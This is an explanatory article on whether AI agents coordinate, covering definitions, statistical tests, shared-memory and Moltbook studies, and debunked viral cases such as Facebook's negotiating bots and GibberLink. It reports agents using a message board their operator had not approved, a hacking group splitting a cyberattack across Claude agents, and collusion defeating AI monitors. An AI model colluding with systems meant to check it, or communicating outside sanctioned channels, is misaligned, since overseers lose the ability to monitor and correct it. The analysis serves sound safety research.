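# Evidence for and against claims that AI systems are coordinating with each other

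## What people claim when they say AI systems are coordinating

AI systems coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another. Developers design much of this coordination deliberately, building products in which one AI system divides up a job and passes the pieces to others. The public argument is about cases that nobody seems to have arranged, in which programs exchange odd messages or turn out to have been helping each other. Such cases have more than once produced headlines about machines conspiring. Some observers have gone further. Elon Musk, for example, called Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "the very early stages of the singularity", as Kahn reported in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026).

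People who say that AI systems are coordinating may mean only that one program's output changed another's, or they may mean that the programs share a plan and are hiding it from their owners. Evidence that settles the first claim may have no bearing on the second.

### Models, agents and instances

A large language model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to produce text, including answers, translations and computer code. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can use tools and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or doing things on the web, with little or no human oversight. In practice, an agent is a model running in a loop. Software gives the model a task, the model replies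 with an action, and the software carries it out and shows the model the result. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps.

The input to a model is its prompt. The operator, the person or company running the agent, usually writes a standing part of it, the system prompt, which sets out the job, the tools and the rules. In an experiment at Tampere University in Finland, reported in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave agents short arithmetic tasks and a system prompt offering four operations: list the entries in a store, read one, write one, or submit an answer. The prompt described the store as a convenience attached to the agent's workspace, stated how many steps the agent had left, and included a request to check the workspace again before submitting. It did not mention any other agent.

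Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Researchers use it as a clue to why an agent did something. In the Tampere experiment, an agent that had only half the numbers it needed reasoned that the other half "has not been supplied", so it would save what it had. Another agent later used that saved number. Nothing in the quoted reasoning refers to a partner.

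An instance is one running copy of a model. Software is cheap to copy, so a developer can pay for training once and then run millions of instances, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out. Two instances can have identical weights and still have no information about each other, because each works only from its own prompt and the record of its own steps. When agents do interact, each may be dealing with what *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes as "for all intents and purposes a clone". Human groups have no real parallel to this, which is the main reason the behaviour of AI agents is so easy to misread.

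### How one agent can affect another

One agent can influence another only if something carries information between them. The obvious channel is a direct message, such as the instructions that a coordinating agent sends to the agents working under it. Shared storage works just as well. If one agent leaves a file where another will look, the second can act on it even though neither addressed the other. Biologists call this stigmergy, a term they coined for the way termites build nests by responding to traces of each other's work. Caches, scratch folders and public code repositories can all carry information between agents in this way, though the engineers who set them up may never have thought of them as a means of communication.

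Public posts are a third channel. On a site such as Moltbook, a post becomes part of the input of every agent that reads it, so one agent's remark about robot consciousness can lead others to make similar remarks. Prices can also carry information, so blocking messages between agents does not isolate them. A program that sets prices for one shop can respond to a rival's prices, and the rival's program can respond in turn, without either sending a message.

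### Coordination and its neighbours

Two people carrying a table down a staircase are coordinating because each slows down when the other does. Passing information without this kind of adjustment is not enough. Abrahamsson and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any case in which an agent reads an entry that a different agent wrote. Their looser sense includes a run in which two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their results under the same name. One of them read back the other's number, 77, judged it incorrect and submitted its own answer of 52, unchanged by what it had read. To test for coordination in the stricter sense, the researchers gave each agent in a pair half of a calculation and counted the runs in which both submitted the right joint result.

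Correlated behaviour is similar action that has a common cause, without the actors influencing each other. When rain starts, for example, everyone on a street opens an umbrella within a few seconds without copying anyone. Among AI agents, the common cause may be the same model, training or prompt. Hammond and colleagues note that the decisions of two AI systems can become correlated through a shared cause as well as through communication. A hundred instances of one model that all give the same strange answer may therefore be responding to a common cause without influencing each other.

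Orchestration is coordination that a person or developer has set up, much as cooks in a restaurant coordinate by following the head chef's plan. In AI products, the usual arrangement is an orchestrator agent that splits up a task and hands the parts to subagents.

Unsanctioned coordination is coordination that the people in charge neither asked for nor allowed, such as pupils passing notes during an exam. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) applies the term to agents that collude "in settings meant to be independent".

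Anderson's wording conflates collusion with unauthorised coordination. Collusion is coordination at someone else's expense, as when two petrol stations on the same road both keep their prices high and drivers pay more. The collusion is explicit if the owners agree to this by telephone, and tacit if each only watches the other's price board and learns not to undercut it. The owners may welcome either kind, and AI agents can likewise collude with the full approval of the people who run them. Agents can also coordinate without permission and harm no one, for example by reusing each other's saved files to finish sooner.

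### Three ways a group of agents can fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but cannot fit their actions together. To demonstrate it, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Both copies had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and each was competent by its own rules, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

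Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. They cite a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a fishing lake, a common pasture or a limit on pollution. The best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

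Collusion is a problem because the agents cooperate in a setting that depends on their not cooperating. A market needs sellers who compete, and a safety check needs a checker that acts independently of the system it examines.

People who are alarmed about AI coordination are nearly always worried about collusion, whereas miscoordination and conflict are failures to work together. Both demonstrations used models that are now old, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They don't expect conflict or collusion to fade in the same way, and more capable models could make both worse.

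### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest meaning of "the AIs are coordinating" is that agents influence each other. A stronger claim is that they do so without anyone telling them to. A still stronger claim is that they do so against their operators' wishes. The strongest claim is that all this is an early stage of a singularity.

Orchestration is enough to establish influence, but it doesn't show whether agents would coordinate unprompted. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude for a spying campaign. As Anderson recounts, the group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking pieces and then had other Claude agents carry them out. The agents worked as a system and did harm, but they were following instructions from the people running them.

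The Tampere experiment supports only the claim about uninstructed coordination. In each run, two of the four agents each held half of a calculation, and each needed a number that only the other could work out. With a shared store, both agents in the pair gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. With private stores that looked the same to the agents as the shared one, the figure was 0 of 50 both times. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate or forbidden them to, so the experiment does not show them coordinating against anyone's wishes.

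"Without being told to" also needs care, because agents can coordinate without being instructed to and still depend heavily on their instructions. When Abrahamsson and colleagues deleted the request to check the workspace again before submitting, the number of runs in which agents of one OpenAI model read each other's entries fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. That request would be ordinary advice for someone working alone, yet it determined whether the agents found each other's work.

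To show that agents acted against their operators' wishes, an investigator has to establish what the operators wanted and, ideally, whether the agents could have known it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provide such evidence in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were using a message board the company had not approved.

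The claim that this will lead to a singularity differs from the others because it involves AI improving itself. A singularity is a hypothesised point at which AI improves itself so fast that humans can no longer predict or control the change. The core idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the name, which he traced to a remark John von Neumann made in the 1950s. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

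Good's argument concerns improvement from one generation of machines to the next. Coordination is not enough to produce a singularity, because AI systems that coordinate may perform better without becoming able to design more capable systems. On Good's account it is also unnecessary, since a single machine of the kind he described could start the process alone.

The link between AI coordination and superhuman intelligence has a respectable source. Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including the possibility that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) similarly expect the next leap in intelligence to come from societies of humans and agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they describe "embryonic glimpses" of it in Moltbook. Even on their view, agents talking to each other would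 be evidence of such a leap only if the talk made the whole group markedly more capable.

### Why independence matters for safety

Whether AI agents coordinate matters regardless of any talk of a singularity, because many safeguards rest on the assumption that AI systems act independently. Bengio and colleagues describe the standard strategy, defence-in-depth, as several layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails the others still hold. If a monitoring model misses one harmful action in ten, and a second monitor has the same error rate but its misses are unrelated to those of the first, the pair will miss one in a hundred. If the second monitor is instead a copy with the same blind spots, the pair will still miss one in ten, even if the two never communicate.

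Collusion is a more direct threat because several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe use one system to check, criticise or attack another. Hammond and colleagues observe that these schemes depend on the systems not having the same objective. A checker that cooperates with the system it is checking will approve whatever that system does. The researcher Eric Drexler has argued that developers can prevent this fairly easily by restricting communication between systems and building and training them in different ways. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few studies have tested how well the schemes withstand collusion.

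Safety testers make a similar assumption when they examine agents one at a time. Several models that each pass a test alone can together carry out a cyberattack if someone splits the attack into steps that look innocent. More generally, Bariach and Law point out that agents that are each aligned, meaning they act on human values, are not necessarily aligned as a group.

Correlated failure and coordination need different remedies. Developers can address correlated failure by using a variety of models, and Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, preferably from different model families. Developers can address coordination by finding the channel the systems use, then closing it or logging what passes through it. Different models can still collude through a shared folder, and copies of one model can still make the same mistake at the same time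 even when they can't communicate.

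## How to tell coordination from behaviour that only looks like it

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) uses the example of two friends who both jump off a bridge to show how little we can infer about the cause from the jumping alone. The second friend may have copied the first. They may have become friends because both enjoy danger, and each would have jumped alone. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was breaking apart and jumping was safer than staying. Holding back the first friend would have tended to keep the second on the bridge only if the second was copying.

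AI agents raise the same difficulty in a worse form, because they may be copies of one model working from the same prompt.

### Rival explanations for a striking exchange

A screenshot of two agents agreeing to keep a secret from their owners has at least six possible explanations. One is that the agents came up with the plan without human help and will act on it.

A person may have written the messages, or told an agent to write them. This was easy on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site's exposed database let people post as any agent they liked. It also reports that the site's supposed 1.5 million agents belonged to roughly 17,000 human accounts, so one person could stage a whole conversation. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to human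 marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

The agents may be playing a part. Language models learn from novels and internet forums, so an agent on a forum for robots may well write what robots say in stories, and may also write what people say on forums. *Moltbook*, a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an agent that thanked another for a useful tip and recalled how it "used to spend weeks" debating software design, although agents of its kind had existed for only a few weeks.

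Two agents that share a model and prompt can produce the same odd phrase or plan without any contact between them. Agents may also be working together because a developer put them on a team, which is called orchestration, and the screenshot may not show the instructions. Finally, the exchange may be a fluke. If agents produce enough text, some of it will look sinister by accident, and people share those passages.

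Several of these can be true at once. A person might ask an agent for something dramatic, get a scene in the style of science fiction, and post the best of twenty attempts.

### Independence once the context is fixed

Statisticians separate a shared cause from influence by holding the shared cause fixed. Let a1 and a2 be the actions of two agents, and let C be everything the agents have in common before either can affect the other, such as their model, their prompt and the day's news. If neither influences the other, then

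P(a1, a2 | C) = P(a1 | C) × P(a2 | C)

The vertical bar means "given". Among cases with the same C, the probability of both actions is the product of their separate probabilities, so knowing what one agent did doesn't help predict what the other did. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this by saying that C "screens off" one event from the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains.

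In an invented example, two copies of a model each write one post a day on a site whose front page carries a story about lobsters on half of all days. Each copy mentions lobsters with probability 0.8 on those days and 0.1 on other days, or on 45% of days overall. If the copies had nothing in common, both would mention lobsters on the same day about 20% of the time, but they do so 32.5% of the time. The front page explains all of this excess, which could otherwise be mistaken for influence. When an analyst sorts the days by front page, both copies mention lobsters on 64% of story days (0.8 × 0.8) and 1% of other days (0.1 × 0.1), as expected if neither copy influences the other. If both mentioned lobsters on 75% of story days, with each copy still at 80%, something besides the story would be connecting them.

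Influence through a channel breaks the equality because one agent's action changes the probability of the other's. The test can detect this only if the analyst leaves the channel out of C. If C includes the message that the first agent sent, the two agents can look independent again. Leaving the channel out is difficult when agents work from a common history. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), a study of agents sharing a limited resource, attributes overloads to agents that reason in similar ways about the same past events. If that history includes the agents' own earlier moves, it is both part of their shared context and a route by which they affect one another.

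The equality concerns probabilities, so testing it takes many comparable cases. A screenshot supplies one.

### Why the shared context is hard to fix

An investigator can control only for factors they have thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two unrelated commuters, Harry and Johnny, who usually take the 8 a.m. train to Washington. Both tend to wait for the next train if that one is full or has no dining car. Someone who controlled for crowding but didn't know about the dining car would find that the commuters' choices still matched, and might conclude that they had been in touch.

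AI agents can make the same choice without communicating because their prompts share a detail that people would easily overlook. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested groups of four agents that could not communicate with each other. Each agent chose whether to take part in an activity, and the group scored best when about a third of its members did. The prompt also contained a long random identifier that was irrelevant to the task. When all four agents received the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91% of groups with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the agents had chosen independently at the same average rates, all four would have matched in 19% and 22% of groups, respectively.

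The agents behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. Without any identifier, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected if the agents chose independently, so the identical wording of the rest of the prompt was not enough to produce the effect. Telling the agents to choose at random and independently weakened the effect, but 61% and 69% of groups were still unanimous. Using models from different companies may not prevent it either. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the same identifiers to GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models, GPT-6 Sol's answers matched the Gemini models' in 91% to 95% of cases, against 53% expected by chance. An observer who saw only the choices would have had good reason to suspect a secret signal.

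The fact that one agent acted first also doesn't settle whether the agents coordinated. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone cannot separate influence from hidden similarity, except under strong assumptions. A person's past behaviour is evidence of their hidden traits. Because friends tend to have similar traits, that behaviour also helps predict what their friends will do next, even if no one copies anyone. Researchers can address this by measuring the traits that lead people either to form the tie or to behave as they do. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), this is generally impossible with human subjects unless researchers have a high degree of control over data collection and can gather very rich data.

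Experimenters working with AI agents do have that control. They can give two agents identical prompts and then change one thing. People watching a public network of agents usually cannot even see the prompts.

### Checks that separate the explanations

The easiest check is provenance, the record of who or what produced a message and under which instructions. An agent called Eudaemon_0 worried observers of Moltbook by campaigning for encrypted messaging between agents. Astral Codex Ten found that the agent's own human user had made the messaging app it preferred. Account verification can't replace a full record. A Moltbook account in the name of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a tender message about Musk, and Grok's real Twitter account had verified the Moltbook account. A person later admitted to arranging this with an exploit. Where records are missing, researchers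 must rely on indirect signs such as the timing of an account's posts. Good provenance can rule out a human author or a hidden orchestrator, but not role-play or a shared prompt.

Removing the channel is a much stronger check because it changes one thing and leaves C alone. Abrahamsson and colleagues did this by giving agents private stores, which brought joint success down to zero. The same comparison also bears on intent. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, saved their half of the calculation in 50 of 50 runs when a partner could see it and in 50 of 50 when nobody could, as they would if they were keeping notes for themselves. The researchers also searched the reasoning of the 381 agents in the original runs that needed a partner's number and had read another agent's entry, and found that only 21 mentioned any other party. The experiment therefore shows that the agents influenced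 each other, but it gives no good reason to think that they wrote in order to be read.

When nobody can switch off the channel, analysts may shuffle the recorded data instead. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether Moltbook agents learned from votes. It measured whether agents' later posts moved towards their own popular posts and away from their unpopular ones, then repeated the measurement with the scores shuffled among the posts. The results were almost the same, so the votes seem to have had next to no effect. But shuffling the recorded scores does not change what the agents saw. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), another study of Moltbook, warns that its own shuffles "test structural sensitivity, not real-world interventions".

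A shuffling test can also give a meaningless result if the data are filtered incorrectly. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed the logs of a small German wiki on which thousands of agents, calling themselves OpenAI models, had posted messages. It counted how many pairs of edits made to the same page within a day came from different agents, and compared that count with counts from logs in which the agents' names had been shuffled. The first attempt found coordination, with a probability of about 0.0005 that chance would produce as high a count, but this result was invalid because the program had already discarded every pair in which one agent made both edits. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, so no shuffled log could have a higher count.

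Correcting the mistake reversed the result: an agent's edit was followed by another of its own more often than chance would predict. Yet the agents were passing messages, and about a third of the edits contained language typical of messaging. The statistic missed this because of long sessions in which one agent built up a page. Neither the mistaken result nor the corrected one was a good guide to whether the agents were coordinating.

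An investigator can set a baseline by running copies of the same model on the same prompt with no contact between them, then count only the similarity between the suspected agents that exceeds it. Shalizi and Thomas describe a version of this method that Elwert and Christakis used with people. Elwert and Christakis looked for a third person who resembled the subject's friend but could not have influenced the subject. If the subject's behaviour tracks the friend's more closely than the third person's, the difference is presumably due to influence. With AI agents, an isolated copy can be a nearly exact match for the agent it stands in for.

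A message is stronger evidence of coordination if it refers to something specific and the recipient then acts differently. Li and colleagues compared the posts that Moltbook agents wrote before and after commenting on someone else's post. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than the earlier ones were, and using random posts from the same day instead gave much the same result. This is evidence against lasting influence on what agents write about, but the comparison would not detect an agent that took a piece of advice once and used it elsewhere.

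Agents that read each other's entries by accident can also appear to be coordinating. In a version of the shared-store experiment with different wording, agents running on the small model GPT-5 nano read each other's entries in 17 of 50 runs. In most of those runs, the agents had happened to save their own numbers under the same name, such as "calc". When Abrahamsson and colleagues excluded names that the reader had also used, only 2 of the 17 runs remained, and no pair in any run reached the joint answer.

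Astral Codex Ten proposes looking for causes and effects outside the conversation. For example, if agents start a religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath, we can check whether they stop using tools that day in their ordinary work. A few Moltbook agents tentatively planned a strike for 1 March, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, said that even a small one would make him take the site more seriously. This check makes it less important whether the agents are role-playing, because actions taken in a role still have real effects.

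Repeating an experiment guards against flukes and faults in the setup. When a researcher rebuilt the shared-store experiment without having seen the original code, the main pattern held, but agents running on GPT-5.4 mini read each other's entries in 7 of 28 usable runs, compared with 26 of 49 in the original. In another version, Claude Haiku 4.5 was missing from the results because it often wrote a sentence before its command and the software rejected such replies. A single run of that version would have suggested that the model could not do the task.

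### A measure for groups that exchange no messages

Agents may adjust to one another through a common signal, with no messages to read or block. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The only signal the agents get after each round is whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents are playing. If all ten react in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to react differently from one another.

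Riedl's measure builds on mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources give about an outcome into three parts. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information is available from only one of them, and synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, if the outcome is whether two fair coin tosses match, all the information is synergistic, because seeing one coin doesn't help predict the outcome but seeing both determines it.

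This helps with copies of a model because, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can supply only redundant information. A thousand identical replies therefore contain no synergy. But redundancy does not rule out influence, since one agent copying another also produces redundancy.

One of the tests that Riedl uses computes the score

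S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X now; V next)

where I is mutual information, V is the group's error, and X is how far one agent's guess lies from an equal share of the target. The sum runs over all ten agents. A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up. Riedl compares the score with shuffled versions of the data. One shuffle breaks the link between guesses and the agents that made them, while another shifts guesses in time, which keeps each agent's own pattern but spoils its alignment with the rest.

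In the main experiment, 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents played with plain instructions, 200 with an invented personality for each agent, and 200 with personalities plus advice to think about what the others might do. Synergy was above zero in all three sets. Only the last set showed stable alignment, meaning that the guesses of three agents taken together carried information about the group's next error. Groups in that set did not win significantly more often than the others. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups high in both tended to do better. That fits the game, in which agents have to pursue the same total by different means.

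These results support a claim about groups on average. Only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than chance would produce, and the evidence became strong only when Riedl pooled the groups. The measure therefore can't be used to determine whether a particular conversation was coordinated. It also can't distinguish agents influencing one another through the feedback from agents responding to the same input, because every guess affects the feedback and all ten agents receive it. Riedl adds that synergy describes how parts relate to a whole and does not imply sophisticated thought or consciousness.

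### How far a finding should change one's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how much a finding favours a claim. It is the probability of the finding if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's odds before the finding by this ratio gives its odds after the finding.

In an invented case, the odds that a group of agents is coordinating start at 1 to 100. Then a post in which the agents appear to plot goes viral. The probability of such a post is 0.9 if they are coordinating, but role-play, pranks and shared prompts make it 0.6 even if they aren't. The post is therefore 1.5 times as likely if they are coordinating, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 100. Although the post is alarming, it raises the probability of coordination only from about 1% to about 1.5%.

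Suppose instead that investigators close the channel and the agents' joint performance collapses. If a collapse has a probability of 0.9 under coordination and 0.02 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 45. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 100 by 45 gives 45 to 100, or a probability of about 31%. Coordination is now much more probable, but still less likely than not because it started out so improbable. The same result from a second team would multiply the odds by 45 again and raise the probability to about 95%, provided the two tests could not have gone wrong for the same reason. If both teams used the same faulty software, the second result would add little.

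Selection further weakens the viral post as evidence of coordination. Suppose that one post in 10,000 is alarming purely by chance. Among 100,000 posts there will be about ten alarming ones, and the chance of there being none is 0.9999^100,000, or less than one in 20,000. Li collected 226,938 Moltbook posts from two weeks, which would include about 23 alarming ones at the same rate. Since people share the alarming posts and ignore the rest, the public will almost certainly see one whether or not any agents are coordinating, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

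Researchers can avoid picking only the examples that look like coordination by deciding what to look for before they look, or by examining posts drawn at random. Ezaki and colleagues wrote down 89 predictions before collecting the relevant data and published the outcome of every one, including the 21 that failed.

### When finding nothing counts

Agents coordinating in secret might leave no visible trace, so the weight of a clean record depends on how likely the search was to find coordination. If a search would uncover real coordination nine times out of ten, finding none cuts the odds of coordination to roughly a tenth of what they were. If it would succeed only one time in twenty, finding none barely changes the odds.

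If secret coordination leaves no traces, as the objection assumes, then a strange public post is not a sign of it. Someone who counts such a post as evidence of a conspiracy can't also count the absence of posts as evidence of a better-hidden one.

A search can miss communication that nobody has hidden if it looks for the wrong words. This happened to Murtuza, who first searched the wiki for ordinary English words such as "message", "reply" and "contact", and found 33 relevant edits among 13,692. The count was suspicious because it had stayed at exactly 33 after 3,175 edits were added, including those to the busiest page. Samples of the raw text showed that the agents wrote about a "relay", a "cohort" and a "timer", and a search using that vocabulary found 4,320 edits. Before treating an empty result as reassuring, an investigator should therefore try the search on a case where communication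 is known to exist.

It also matters whether the agents had anything to find. In the main shared-store experiment, agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash never read each other's entries because they saved little or nothing for a partner to read. When Abrahamsson and colleagues put the missing numbers in the store before the agents started, both agents gave the right answer in all 50 runs, so they were able and willing to read what was there.

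Closing a channel between agents avoids much of the problem of secrecy, because investigators don't have to recognise or understand the messages. If the agents' results depend on information passing through the channel, the results will get worse when it is closed, whatever form the information took. If nothing changes, that is good evidence that the results did not depend on that channel, though they may have depended on another that the investigators did not know to close.

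## Viral reports from 2017 to 2025

Well before Moltbook, three reports of AI systems talking to each other spread widely. In each case, the developers published enough about the set-up for others to check the report.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots at Facebook's AI laboratory to haggle. Two agents saw the same five to seven books, hats and balls and had to agree on how to divide them. Each had private point values for the items, adding up to 10, and the researchers chose the values so that they could not both score 10. After talking, each agent separately reported what the deal was. Both scored zero if they gave up or their reports conflicted.

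The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people hired online. This made them fluent but too ready to compromise, so the researchers added reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and those that score well become more likely. The credit for each word an agent wrote was

γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

where r is the agent's score in that negotiation, μ is the average score so far, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the word's position in it. The discount γ was 0.95, which gives later words more credit. If the average is 5 points and an agent scores 8, its closing word gets a credit of 3 and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.8.

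Nothing in this formula refers to English. In an example recounted in a Snopes fact check, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, described an agent that repeats "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. If its partner understood, the agent would score the same as if it had asked in a proper sentence. A partner that can interpret only ordinary human language would probably not understand, so an agent paired with one has an incentive to stay close to English. When the researchers let both agents learn at once, each could adapt to the other's odd phrasing, and the pair drifted away from human language.

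The researchers dealt with this by letting only one agent learn, against a frozen partner that imitated people, and by giving the learner one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. Some drift remained. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on human messages, although Lewis and colleagues point out that this may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

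It is less clear how much information the drifted agents exchanged. In the transcript that made the story famous, an agent called Alice repeats a line like "balls have zero to me to me to me" six times with almost no change, and its partner, Bob, answers with strings of "i" and "everything else". Kahn translates one of Bob's lines as "I'll have three, and you have everything else", but the transcript alone can't confirm that reading, and Alice's lines look more like the output of a stuck program than an efficient code. A Facebook spokesperson said that conversations like this sometimes ended in a deal, according to Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). That is some evidence that the agents exchanged information, though two agents can also settle on the same split by luck. A better test would have been to scramble the words and check whether the deals got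 worse, but Lewis and colleagues published neither such a test nor a success rate for the drifted pairs.

The phrase "their own language" came from Facebook, which wrote in its blog post of 14 June 2017 that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". A month later the magazine Fast Company reported that the researchers had noticed the new language and added, "Then they stopped it", a line quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*. The next day Elon Musk warned American state governors that AI was a threat to civilisation, and he and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, soon argued about it in public.

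By the end of July, news outlets were reporting the story as an emergency. Quartz cites the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced most of the Indian coverage to one news agency. The agency had relied on the website Tech Times, which had relied on another website, Inquisitr. Inquisitr had lifted the dialogue from Fast Company and compared the episode to the Terminator films. Readers who saw the story in several newspapers could easily have mistaken the repetition for independent confirmation.

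The claim that Facebook "shut down" the bots was true only in a limited sense. Mike Lewis told Snopes that the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots misused English, because it wanted bots that could talk to people, and had then changed the training. He added, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." Batra complained that by the newspapers' standard, every researcher who ends a job on a computer is shutting down AI. The Independent amended the text of *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) to deny any panic, but kept the headline.

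The bots did coordinate in that each responded to the other's offers, but the researchers had built them to do that. The researchers had neither told the bots to use codewords nor forbidden it, and any codewords they used helped them with their assigned task.

### GibberLink

In February 2025 a video showed an AI agent phoning a hotel about a wedding. After the caller said it was an AI agent, the receptionist said it was one too, and the two switched from English to chirps that sounded like an old modem. Tom's Guide's *What is 'Gibberlink'?* reported that the video had more than 13.7 million views. BroBible's *Video Of AI Chatbots Speaking To One Another Using A ‘Secret Language’* quoted a Forbes article that asked what happens when technology "starts talking in ways we can't understand".

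Two engineers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, had programmed the switch at a London hackathon run by the voice-software company ElevenLabs. According to *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, each agent had a tool, a piece of code that the model can choose to run, and an instruction to use it once it had identified the other party as an AI agent and that party had agreed to switch. Using the tool ended the voice call and started ggwave, an existing open-source program that sends data as sound. In a Q&A reproduced in the same post, Starkov answered "Nope!" when asked whether the agents had come up with the protocol on their own.

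According to ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, neither agent was told in advance that the other was an AI. But the caller announced that it was one, so the receptionist had little to work out. The switch was orchestrated. The agents chose when to make it, but under conditions that people had written, and everything they switched to was already in place.

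The chirps weren't secret either. The devices in the video display the messages as text, and anyone can decode the recording by playing it into a free web page. Speaking to Euronews (2025), Pidkuiko compared the technology to QR codes, which any phone can read even though people can't. He also reviewed other clips circulating by then. In many of them, the phones weren't communicating at all, and someone had edited in the sounds.

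Sending a sentence through ggwave also takes about as long as saying it, or longer. Heise's *When AI talks to AI* gives ggwave's speed as 8 to 16 bytes a second, or roughly 8 to 16 letters, while a person speaking at 150 words a minute gets through about 15 letters and spaces a second. An ElevenLabs employee had advertised the protocol as "80% more efficient", but any saving has to come from shorter messages or from not having to generate and recognise speech.

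Like journalists, ElevenLabs used the language of secrecy, calling the project "AI's secret language" on its promotional page, *Gibberlink*.

### Two Claudes in conversation

The third case comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's testing. Researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom". The instances had no task, no scripted switch and no reward for a deal, and no human took part.

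In 90–100% of these conversations, the two quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend towards from different starting points. Later accounts sometimes confuse the rate for discussing consciousness with the rate for reaching bliss. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post, gives the share of conversations reaching bliss as about 100%, while the system card gives it as "most".

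In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who ran the conversations recalled being startled that they all followed much the same course. This similarity is correlated behaviour, because the pairs had no contact with one another but shared a model and had similar prompts. Within each conversation, the two instances also influenced each other, since each reply became part of the other's input.

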